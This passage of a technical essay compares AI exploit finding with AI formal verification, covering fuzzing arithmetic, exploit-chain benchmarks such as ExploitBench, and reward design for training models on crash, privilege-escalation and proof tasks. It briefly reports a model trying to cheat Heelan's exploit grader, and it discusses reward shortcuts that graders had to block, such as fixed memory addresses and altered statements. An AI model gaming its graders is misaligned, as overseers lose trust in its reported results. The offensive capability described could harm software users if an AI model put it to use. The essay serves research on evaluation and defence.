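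In the last experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters saw Dafny's error messages and had up to four attempts at each task, with a smaller reward for later successes. The share of held-out tasks it verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The 9.7% that Tan gives as the starting point in the abstract was a different model's average reward for single attempts, under a different reward scheme. Tan acknowledges that comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the error messages. That effect may be small, because the model rarely repaired a failed proof. Of 90 successful held-out runs in the logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt.

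A specification can also be too strong. If no program can satisfy it, every honest attempt gets zero reward. For this reason, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with similar safeguards against cheating, also accepts a proof that the specification cannot be satisfied.

### Defects outside the proof

Philipp's agents produced about 78,000 lines of code, including encryption libraries and a messaging program, and the verifier proved all 49,280 obligations. Testing still found serious errors, including one in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest size. At that size the code passed the official tests as well as its proofs, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

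Another error was in SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines. The agent's code combined two inputs to the encryption key in the wrong order. When Philipp tried the code with the standard OpenSSH software, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted packet failed.

For both components, Philipp had proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and out-of-bounds accesses. Neither defect was a run-time error, so no proof obligation covered it. Philipp also points out that a program can compute the right answer and still leak secrets through the time it takes.

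Other defects are in software that the proof assumes is correct. A group of ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem.) *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) reports an April 2026 test in which Claude fuzzed lean-zip with the proofs and documentation removed, so that Claude would not know the code was verified. About 105.8 million runs over 19 hours produced four crashing inputs.

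None of them revealed a memory error in the verified code. One bug was in the part that reads archive files, which no theorem covered. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. A crash grader could correctly reward an input that triggered the overflow while a proof grader correctly rewarded the proof of the compression theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover the runtime.

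Verified products have had worse problems. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) lists sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects from one maker of verified cryptography. Some were in unverified code around the verified core, but others involved wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. The paper is Symbolic Software's own account of flaws it found in another company's products.

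### Are specifications the hard part?

Faster proof search may not help defenders much if a valid proof can establish the wrong property. Keles, a software researcher, argued this in the December 2025 essay *Test, Don't (Just) Verify*. Most programs have no formal specification, and often the only complete description of what a program should do is the program itself. A model can translate an English description into a formal one, but no program can check that the translation captures what the person meant.

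In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that there are serious gaps between the property people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and what happens in reality. A proof about code closes only the second gap. Hatfield-Dodds was mainly criticising proposals to prove AI systems safe, and broadly favours using AI to write verified software.

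Specifications can take a lot of work. Tan cites a mathematics project in which a team of experts spent a month translating the statement of one theorem into Lean. As proofs take less effort, specifications account for more of the remaining work. Philipp estimates that FrodoKEM took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer, and concludes that the bottleneck is moving to writing and reviewing specifications.

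The objection is much weaker for properties that are the same in every program. For example, nobody has to write a new specification saying that a program must not write outside its memory, and SPARK's verifier generates the proof obligations for this automatically.

The largest demonstration is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program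 fail. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Unlike Philipp's proofs, these don't depend on the compiler being correct, because they concern the compiled code.

The same fuzz test can therefore supply a crash task and a proof task. For a given program and size limit, exactly one of them has a solution.

Developers can also reuse existing code as a specification by requiring a new program to give the same output as the old one on every input. Nobody then has to write down what the old program does. The lf-lean project generated equivalence specifications of this type automatically when translating from Rocq to Lean. They are useful when someone rewrites a C library in a safer language or makes it faster, but the new program must also reproduce the old one's mistakes.

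With either kind of specification, someone still has to say what a new program is for. A proof that FrodoKEM never crashes would not have revealed the encoding error. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles accepts that AI has brought verification into the mainstream but similarly warns that verified systems can still have bugs. So the objection holds for proofs that a program does its job, but largely fails for proofs of memory safety.

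Crash graders have almost the same limit, since detecting flaws in access or business rules also requires a check written for each application. The need for specifications therefore gives exploit finding a clear advantage only where an attacker can recognise success without knowing the program's full purpose, for example by obtaining a password.

### The two signals compared

Checking for a crash is usually faster than checking a proof. In the lean-zip test, 16 fuzzers together made about 1,500 runs per second. A kernel can check a short proof in a fraction of a second, but a solver may need 10 seconds or more for one hard proof obligation, and verifying all of Philipp's collection takes hours. Tan's first experiment called the verifier about 200,000 times, and Tan counts those calls among the parts of training that use the most resources.

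A failed attempt also gives less guidance in proof search. Keles notes that a person or model can keep looking for a proof of a false statement without any sign that none exists, whereas one counterexample shows that the statement is false. Keles therefore recommends random testing alongside proof, so that a crashing input can end a hopeless search.

| | Crash signal | Proof signal |
|---|---|---|
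| Cost of a check | Usually one or two runs of the program | A fraction of a second for a short proof in a kernel; seconds to hours with a solver |
| Determinism | Same result each time for most memory errors; less reliable if the flaw depends on timing | Same verdict each time from a kernel; a solver's verdict can change with its version, time limit or the order of assumptions |
| False acceptances | The input triggers a different bug from the one the task asked for, or the model copied a leaked answer | The proof has a hidden gap, an added axiom or an altered statement; the checker has a bug; the specification is too weak |
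| False rejections | The right flaw crashes in an unexpected place, or also crashes an incompletely patched version | Rare with a kernel; common with a solver, which can time out on true statements |
| What a success establishes | This input makes this program fail, though an attacker may have no use for the failure | The stated property holds for every input the statement covers, if the checker and any unverified software are sound |

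## The shape of the two search spaces

If P(x) means "the function handles input x safely", a bug finder tries to show ∃x ¬P(x), that some input is unsafe, and a verifier tries to show ∀x P(x), that every input is safe. The bug finder needs only one input that fails on one path through the code, while the verifier's proof has to cover every path. Such a proof usually has many parts, and a gap in any of them makes the whole proof invalid.

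A failed search is inconclusive for both exploits and proofs, but failed tests allow a rough estimate of how common crashes are, while failed proof attempts don't support any similar estimate. Suppose a tester runs a million random inputs and none crashes. If more than about three random inputs in a million caused a crash, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. Böhme (2023), in a talk on the mathematics of fuzzing, calls the remaining danger the residual risk. But attackers don't choose inputs at random, and this test would almost always miss a flaw that only one input in a trillion triggers.

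Models can also be wrong about when a search is hopeless. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested two models in long runs at exploiting known flaws in the V8 browser engine. The models often wrote that a goal was impossible. A DeepSeek model later reached the goal in the same run in about 11% of these cases, and a Xiaomi model did so in about 14%.

### Any one bug, or every obligation

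Suppose a program has 20 bugs, and a single audit by a model has a 2% chance of finding each one. If the discoveries are independent, the audit has a 0.98^20, or 67%, chance of missing all 20, so it finds at least one 33% of the time. An attacker who can use any of the bugs needs three audits on average, although finding a particular bug takes an average of 50.

Suppose a safety proof has 20 obligations, and the model proves each with probability 50% per try. If the tries are independent, one attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

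The verifier can check each obligation separately, though. If the model keeps the proofs that pass and retries only the rest, each obligation takes two tries on average, and all 20 take 40. In general, k obligations with success probability p take an average of (1/p)^k attempts if all must succeed in the same attempt, but only k/p if the model can keep each success.

| Goal | Average cost |
|---|---|
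| Find any one of 20 bugs | 3 audits |
| Find all 20 bugs | About 180 audits |
| Prove all 20 obligations in a single attempt | About 1,000,000 attempts |
| Prove 20 obligations, checking each separately | 40 tries at one obligation |

An audit covers the whole program and a try covers one obligation, so the rows don't show which takes less work in practice. They do show that an attacker's advantage comes from needing only one bug. A defender who looks for bugs to fix must find all 20, which takes about 60 times as many audits, and can't tell from the last audit that no bugs are left.

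In practice, attempts don't all have the same chance of success. Anthropic ran three of its models 50 times on each of 18 known flaws. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 trials, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so for only one. Proof attempts vary too. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a system that proved 79.2% of 4,257 lemmas at the first try. If every try had had that same chance of success, the hardest lemma would have needed about five retries, but it needed 28.

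Unequal difficulty hurts the verifier more than the attacker. Suppose 19 of the 20 obligations each have a 90% chance of being proved per try, and the other has a 1% chance. The average obligation is much easier than before, but the proof takes about 121 tries instead of 40, and 100 of them are spent on the hard obligation. An attacker can ignore bugs that are hard to find. If one bug has a 21% chance of discovery and the other 19 have 1% each, the average is still 2%, and an audit still finds at least one bug 35% of the time.

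### Feedback during fuzzing

Bug finding can also require getting several bytes of input right at once. Suppose the message-reading function requires a specific four-byte header before the length byte. A fuzzer that guesses blindly has to get all five bytes right in the same run, which takes 256^5 = 2^40 tries on average, or about a trillion. At the 1,500 runs per second of the lean-zip test, that would take 23 years.

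Most modern fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches. If the function checks the header one byte at a time, a correct first byte makes the function run code that it had not run before. The fuzzer saves that input and varies the next byte. Each byte then takes 256 guesses on average, so all five take about 1,300, which takes less than a second. Because the fuzzer saves each partial success, the guesses for each byte add instead of multiplying, as with the separate proof obligations.

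Actual fuzzers save somewhat less, because they have no information about which byte to change. In Böhme's example, a program crashes on one particular four-character input. Blind guessing takes about four billion tries, a fuzzer with coverage feedback takes about 10,000, and one that also has a better method for choosing which saved input to vary takes about 4,000. A tool that analyses the code and generates one input for each of the program's five paths takes about three. If it covered all five paths and found no crash, it would in principle have proved the program safe. But the analysis takes time, and Böhme notes that a simple fuzzer can outperform a more sophisticated tool by generating inputs much faster.

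Feedback depends on how the program works. If the function compared all four header bytes in one step, a header with three correct bytes would look no better than one with none, and the search would again take over four billion tries. A language model may avoid the problem by reading the header in the source code, but it still has to search when the code doesn't state the answer.

### Verified parts in lf-lean

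The textbook *Logical Foundations* teaches program verification in Rocq through 1,276 statements. More than 90% of them build on earlier ones. The average statement depends on 6.4 others, and the maximum is 61. In February 2026, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* described how AI models translated all of them into Lean and proved that the translations were faithful. Each task went as follows:

1. A program called rocq-dove read the original Rocq code and generated a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
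2. A model wrote the Lean translation.
3. An existing tool converted the Lean back into Rocq, so that the original and the translation were in the same language.
4. The model wrote a Rocq proof that the two were equivalent.
5. A grader checked that the proof was valid, that it proved the theorem from step 1, and that it used no unsupported assumptions. If not, the model revised the translation or the proof.

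In rocq-dove, two data types are equivalent if functions can convert each into the other and back without losing anything. If that were the only rule for logical statements, any true statement would count as a translation of any other, so "1 = 1" could stand in for "this compiler is correct". rocq-dove therefore also requires the components of each statement to match.

When a model tried to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, the number of successes fell by about a factor of three with each additional dependency. No attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. Theorem Labs estimates that this approach would have translated fewer than 20% of the statements.

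The multiplication rule predicts a steady threefold fall if each extra dependency goes right one time in three. At that rate, nine dependencies all go right about once in 20,000 attempts. The models may therefore have had no successes beyond nine because they made too few attempts, rather than because there was a sharp limit on their ability.

The team solved this by giving the model the dependencies as files that it had already translated and verified, so each task covered only the new statement. Models then completed 1,237 of the 1,276 statements, or 97%. The remaining 39 were six very hard statements and 33 blocked by those six. A person solved the six in about 15 hours, and models then finished the other 33. Theorem Labs estimates that doing everything by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years.

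The comparison was not controlled. The 20% figure is an estimate, the team used several models, and difficult statements received more attempts. Dividing up the work also helped little when a statement was itself long. Of the statements with two to four lines of new code, 93% were easy, judged by the computing they required, but none with 20 or more lines were. Still, the contrast is very large and fits the arithmetic.

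The six hard statements also show the weakness of checking parts separately. One failure doesn't waste the other successes, but anything that relies on the missing part can't be completed until that part is.

### Exploit chains

An attacker who wants more than a crash also needs a series of successes. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the exploitation of V8 into 16 capabilities in five tiers, each of which makes the next possible. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining some control inside the engine's sandbox, getting outside the sandbox, and a final tier that includes running code of the attacker's choice. The eight public models tested routinely triggered crashes, but only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, and it did so on just one of the 41 flaws.

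Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the flaws in the main test to run its own code. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 21 after adding runs in which the test software encouraged models to use their whole budget. Brumley's figure, given earlier, is 30. Cheng and colleagues found that only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside the sandbox, and that only Mythos Preview among the models tested could reliably get out of it.

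If an exploit has five stages and each works half the time, an uninterrupted attempt succeeds one time in 32. Checking the stages separately helps, as it does with a proof. ExploitBench lets a model submit work any number of times and permanently credits each capability the model demonstrates, so the model can develop parts in isolation before combining them.

The attacker can still choose which bug to pursue, a choice the verifier lacks. With 20 bugs that each have a one-in-32 chance of leading to a full exploit, one attempt at each gives a 47% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Extra defences make each exploit chain longer, but the attacker needs only one chain to work.

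### Buying more attempts

If a program can check the results, an attacker can spend money on more attempts instead of hiring more experts. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that hacking groups will soon be limited by how many tokens they can use over time, not by how many hackers they employ. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write.)

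Heelan tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. One of Heelan's earlier agents had found a previously unreported flaw in the interpreter, so there was no public exploit to copy. The test had six scenarios with different goals and defences. Most runs had a limit of 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

A program checked whether each exploit worked. In some scenarios, the exploit had to make a network connection, which QuickJS normally cannot do, so a connection showed that the exploit had worked. According to heise online's *AI and Security*, Heelan still caught one of the models trying to cheat.

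The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four, usually in less than an hour. The hardest task, writing a file despite a sandbox and several other defences, took GPT-5.2 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the others Heelan ran alongside it.

Heelan calls a task "industrial" if it meets two conditions. An agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, making good enough decisions that spending more tokens covers more possibilities, and there must be a fast, accurate and automatic way to check the solutions. Exploit development meets both conditions. As the tasks got harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more, and reached the limit of the budget before the limit of the models' abilities. Proof search with a kernel also meets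 both conditions, so by the same argument defenders have the same opportunity to get results by spending more.

It matters more whether the search can take place offline. A failed proof can always be retried, and an attacker can likewise fail a thousand times on a private copy of the software and then use only the exploit that works. But when the attacker is moving around inside a victim's network, one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the operation. If a break-in takes 20 actions and each has a 5% chance of detection, only 36% of break-ins go undetected. Heelan says the QuickJS results provide less information about such tasks. One sign of progress on them would be companies selling agents that fully automate the running of live computer systems, where a mistake such as deleting a database also can't be undone.

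Heelan also points out that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits relied on known gaps in its defences. The V8 results from four months later suggest this difference in scale was a real obstacle for most models. Mythos Preview overcame it much more often than the public models did with the same limit of 300 turns (a turn is one model response and the action that follows it), so the better model mattered more in that comparison than the amount of searching.

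Longer runs help, but the gains shrink. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the DeepSeek model gained an average of 1.57 new capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Results also depend on how the agent uses its budget. On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, Xiaomi's model demonstrated 32.4% of the possible capabilities when it could stop at any time. Making it continue for up to 2,000 turns raised this to 53.3%, and changing how it summarised its earlier work raised it to 67.0%. More tokens do produce more results, as Heelan argues, but the number needed for each new result rises steeply within a run and depends heavily on the model and the software around it.

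### The rising cost of new bugs

Fuzzing has shown diminishing returns on a much larger scale. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. They found that a fuzzer could find the same bugs in half the time with twice the machines. But each fixed increase in the number of bugs found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, so each new bug might, for example, take twice as many machines as the last.

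The study simulated the extra machines rather than running thousands of them. For each doubling, it halved the recorded time of every discovery, which assumes that the machines share their findings instantly. The result about finding the same bugs faster follows directly from this method. The result about new bugs is more informative because it depends on how quickly the rate of discovery fell in the real runs.

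Böhme and Falk explain it by differences in how easy bugs are to trigger. If a random input triggers bug i with probability p_i, the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose there are ten bugs, and one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. Then each doubling of the inputs reveals about one more bug. It takes roughly 16,000 inputs to find the fifth bug and 512,000 to find the tenth. This pattern would disappear if all the bugs were equally easy to find, but the data fit a wide spread of difficulty.

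Each new bug takes more computing power to find, which can favour a defender who searches first. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. Software that nobody has searched is much more exposed. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) reports that two fuzzers, each run for three days on 30 processors, found 4,908 bugs in 675 Ubuntu programs. The researchers didn't run this test on OSS-Fuzz programs, because Google had already fuzzed them so heavily that a few more days were unlikely to find anything new.

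The exponential growth in required compute may not apply to every search method. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated parallel fuzzers had a speedup more than proportional to the number of machines, and suggests that this may cast doubt on Böhme and Falk's rule. Better coordination makes the search more efficient, but some bugs are still harder to find than others.

A different search method is a bigger challenge because it changes which bugs are easy to find. Böhme and Falk's rule compares a fuzzer with more copies of the same fuzzer, and they conclude that people should build better fuzzers instead of just adding machines. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) makes a similar point with a mathematical model in which each bug is harder to find than the last. In the model, a simple fuzzer's discovery rate falls to zero within months, while more varied methods still find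 bugs after ten years, even if they are slower. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but Claude's discovery of hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed is consistent with them. A new AI model can therefore make a heavily searched program easy to attack again, at least until defenders use it too.

### Lemmas that make later proofs cheaper

Proofs can get easier as a project goes on. Suppose 50 functions use the same routine to copy bytes. Once someone proves that the routine never writes more bytes than the caller requests, the proof for each function only has to show that the requested number fits in its buffer. The result about the routine is a lemma, which other proofs can use without proving it again.

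AI agents already reuse lemmas in this way. Ye and colleagues examined 82 runs in which an agent fully verified a software repository. In 80 of them, at least one of the agent's own lemmas helped prove two or more specifications.

An attacker can also reuse parts of an exploit, but a patch may make them useless on updated machines, whereas a lemma remains true as long as the code and definitions it concerns stay the same. If the code changes, proofs that depend on it may need repair. Lemmas about one program's data structures may also be little use in another. Even a good library mainly reduces the effort the average proof takes, and the total effort can still depend on a few hard proofs.

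Smaller lemmas are usually easier to prove. Kan and colleagues ran their system on the same mathematical material in two forms, with 49 lemmas in Rocq and 72 shorter ones in Lean. It proved 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas and 90.3% of the Lean ones on the first try, although the change of proof assistant may explain some of the difference. People had already chosen the lemmas in both cases, and *Logical Foundations* supplied the lemmas for lf-lean. In a new project, the model may have to invent the intermediate statements itself.

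### Why invariants are hard to divide up

The difficulty is clearest with invariants. Suppose the 16-byte buffer now collects several messages. The program tracks the bytes stored with a counter *used*, which starts at 0, and the bytes free with a counter *room*, which starts at 16. It accepts a message of n bytes only if n ≤ *room*, then adds n to *used* and subtracts n from *room*. The program is safe if *used* never exceeds 16.

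The obvious invariant is `used ≤ 16`. It always holds when the program runs, but a verifier can't prove from it alone that each new message preserves it. The invariant allows a state with `used = 10` and `room = 12`, in which a 12-byte message would pass the check and raise `used` to 22. The program never reaches that state, but proving this requires a stronger invariant.

The invariant that works is *used* + *room* = 16, with *room* never negative. Each message takes *n* from one counter and adds it to the other, so the total stays at 16. The original goal doesn't mention *room*, so dividing it into smaller parts would not have produced this invariant.

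An invariant has to meet three conditions together, and a candidate can meet two of them without being any use:

| Candidate | True at the start | Preserved by every message | Implies used ≤ 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| used ≤ 16 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0 = 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| used + room = 16 and room ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The false statement 0 = 1 passes the last two tests because anything follows from a false assumption.)

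The number of conditions a candidate invariant meets is a poor guide to how close it is to correct. The number of functions that share the buffer also matters, because every one of them must preserve the invariant. If 19 of 20 functions preserve a candidate and the last one breaks it, changing the candidate may invalidate the 19 proofs, so the model has to check them again. With fixed obligations, those proofs would stay valid. Finding the invariant is more like guessing a header that the program compares in a single step.

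Finding the invariant is still easier than blind guessing, because the impossible state with used = 10 and room = 12 strongly suggests that the invariant should connect the two counters. Many programs also need only simple invariants, and a prover can sometimes build a complicated one by adding facts it has already proved. But in Ye and colleagues' test, when the strongest agent failed to finish a repository, the specifications it left unproved typically shared a few missing invariants. Ye and colleagues conclude that the agent needed to find those more general statements, and that more attempts at the individual proofs would not have been enough.

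## Rare successes and partial credit in training

A search can work with a success rate of one in a thousand, but successes that rare are much less useful for training. If every rollout in a GRPO group fails, every advantage is zero, so the compute spent on the group doesn't change the model. The same happens when every rollout succeeds.

### How often a group teaches anything

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is therefore

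$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate p | Mixed groups | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 108 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 29 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 16 |
| 0.95 | 56% | 29 |
| 0.999 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

Larger groups don't help much with rare successes. At p = 0.001, 6.2% of 64-rollout groups are mixed, but each uses four times as many rollouts as a group of 16, so it still takes about 1,000 rollouts to get a mixed group. The few mixed groups do have a strong effect, since a lone success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87.

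The average success rate can understate the problem of rare successes, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini eight independent attempts at each of 200 crash tasks from CyberGym. It solved 22% on the first attempt. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about 86% within eight attempts, but it solved 42.5%. On the other 57.5%, all eight attempts failed, so a group of eight rollouts with a pass-or-fail reward would have taught the model nothing.

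Developers can respond by raising the model's success rate before reinforcement learning starts, by generating easier practice tasks, or by rewarding partial progress.

### Imitation before reinforcement learning

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small model on privilege escalation, which means gaining full administrator control of a Linux computer from an ordinary account. Success is easy to check because the grader puts a new random secret in a file that only an administrator can read, and the model succeeds if it obtains the secret.

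The researchers first trained Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, to imitate 2,000 successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then used reinforcement learning on automatically generated practice machines, with a reward of +1 for gaining administrator access and −1 for failing, plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for succeeding quickly. They tested each model ten times on each of 12 held-out scenarios, with a limit of 20 rounds per run. The original model succeeded in 40.8% of runs, the imitation-trained model in 79.2% and the final model in 93.3%. All eight of the final model's failures came from one scenario, which involved a type of weakness the researchers had left out of training.

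Students that imitated runs from a teacher that had not seen the solution succeeded 73.2% of the time on the practice machines, compared with 65.2% for students of a teacher that had. Normann and colleagues suggest that the first group benefited from examples of exploring and recovering from mistakes.

Imitation matters most for a model that almost never succeeds, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes works. Qwen3 4B already succeeded 40.8% of the time, so most groups of attempts would probably have included both successes and failures without any imitation. The study is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning works well once successes are common. Imitation also requires a teacher that can do the task, and the developers of the strongest models may not have one.

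Normann and colleagues considered rewarding intermediate progress but had no reliable way to check it across different types of weakness. They tested a bonus for using fewer rounds, which seems to have backfired. The model often tried familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. By the end of training, it succeeded on 75% of practice runs, compared with 83% without the bonus. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, but the bonus also lowered success by eight points when the researchers combined it with the bonus for speed.

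### Milestones for crash tasks

Du and colleagues considered CyberGym's pass-or-fail result too sparse for GRPO and replaced it with milestones:

| Milestone | How far the attempt got | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No meaningful progress | 0 |
| 1 | Found the faulty code | 0.41 |
| 2 | Built an input file | 0.92 |
| 3 | Submitted the file | 1.25 |
| 4 | The grader accepted the file | 1.61 |
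| 5 | The target ran but did not crash | 1.87 |
| 6 | The target crashed in the wrong way | 2.20 |
| 7 | The input reproduced the recorded flaw | 2.57 |

Suppose one of eight rollouts stops at milestone 3, five at milestone 4, and two reach milestone 6. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all eight fail, so the group provides no training signal. With milestone rewards, the advantages are −1.51 for the rollout at milestone 3, −0.34 for each at milestone 4, and +1.60 for each at milestone 6.

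The drawback is that training now favours two inputs that caused the wrong crash. The original reward scale discouraged this by giving 12 points for milestone 7 and 8 points for milestone 6. But training uses a logarithm of those points, which shrinks the gap between the two milestones to 0.37, slightly less than the reward for finding the faulty code. Still, wrong crashes became rarer in the final test.

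Mastermind trains only a planner, a 35-billion-parameter model that writes a short plan saying where to look in the code, what kind of input to build and how to check it. A separate model carries out the plan and does not change during training. Training on plans takes less compute than training on complete attempts, because a plan is typically about a thousand tokens long and an attempt can involve more than a million. One pass through the 260 training tasks still requires 4,160 attempts, and attempts with GPT-5.5 took an average of 6.8 minutes each.

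Du and colleagues trained the planner with GPT-5.4 mini and then tested it with three models on 200 other tasks:

| Model carrying out the plan | Eight independent attempts | Up to eight attempts, using notes from earlier ones | Notes and an untrained planner | Notes and the trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |
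| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |

Training the planner improved results by 12 to 15 percentage points. The gain over using notes with no planner was smaller, at 4 to 7.5 points, because adding the untrained planner made results worse. Across the three models, 62 tasks ended in a wrong crash with the untrained planner, compared with 35 with the trained one.

It is unclear how much the milestones contributed, because the planner had also learned from example plans before reinforcement learning, and Du and colleagues did not train another planner on pass-or-fail rewards for comparison.

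The milestones may also leave the hardest part of the task unrewarded. GPT-5.4 mini failed all eight independent attempts on 115 tasks. On 93 of them, its best attempt stopped at milestone 4, where the grader had accepted a file but the program hadn't crashed. If most rollouts on a task stop there, the milestones can't show which came closest to triggering the flaw.

### Stages of an exploit

The stages in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench cover the longer path from triggering a flaw to running code. Brumley explains that pass-or-fail scores give very little information on such a hard target because nearly every attempt fails.

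Each of the benchmark's five tiers has its own automatic check. A coverage tool records whether a submission reached the faulty code. The grader then runs the submission on the vulnerable and repaired versions of V8 and compares the results to see whether it triggered the flaw. The grader tests control over memory with a challenge, such as reporting a random value that it has just placed there. The highest tier requires the submission to redirect the program to an unpredictable location or run its own code.

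The grader repeats the challenges with new random values, and a submission must pass all three rounds. This blocks the common shortcut of using a fixed memory address. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained one, and none of them earned credit for it.

The table shows how many of the 41 flaws four of the models took to each stage, counting the best result from three runs:

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
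|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Gained some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight public models, four, including Kimi, could trigger flaws but rarely or never gained control inside the sandbox. The other four gained control but almost never escaped the sandbox.

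These figures come from the paper's main test, where every model used the same software and had 300 turns. Other reported results for GPT-5.5 differ widely. In the paper's additional test with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it ran code on one flaw. According to Bugcrowd's launch post for the benchmark, it ran code on two and got past the sandbox on about half. Brumley said in a later talk that it ran code on 68%. None of these sources explains the differences, and the paper gives the most detail about how its test worked.

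Newer models have moved past these stopping points. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have learned about the flaws in ExploitBench during training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recent V8 flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%.

The percentage on ExploitBench's public leaderboard is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks. Because the benchmark gives partial credit, a model can get a substantial score without completing a single exploit.

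Lee and Brumley designed the grader so that developers could also use it for training, although the paper doesn't report a training run. GPT-5.5 never achieved code execution in the main test, so it would have learned nothing from a reward for that alone. Rewarding the intermediate stages would have given it some successes to learn from on at least 13 flaws.

Some of the flaws are in V8's just-in-time compiler and make it produce incorrect code without an immediate memory error. Sanitizers and comparisons between versions often miss these flaws, so a model can make progress that the second stage doesn't detect.

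Prompts that encourage a model to collect partial credit have mixed effects. In another version of the test, the software reminded models to submit unfinished work and keep going. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini did so on only 8, down from 16. Lee and Brumley advise against using such reminders in training because a model could come to depend on them.

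### Rewards for individual proof steps

A proof assistant already checks a proof one step at a time, so developers can give partial credit without designing stages for each theorem. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these checks into rewards:

1. The model writes several complete proofs of the same theorem.
2. Lean checks each proof and marks any tactic that produces an error.
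3. If the whole proof is valid, every tactic in it gets a reward of 1.
4. If the proof fails, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05. The faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1, because the later steps depend on a mistake.
5. The training program subtracts the group's average success rate from these rewards and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. It applies the adjustment only to the first token of each tactic, which usually names the kind of step.

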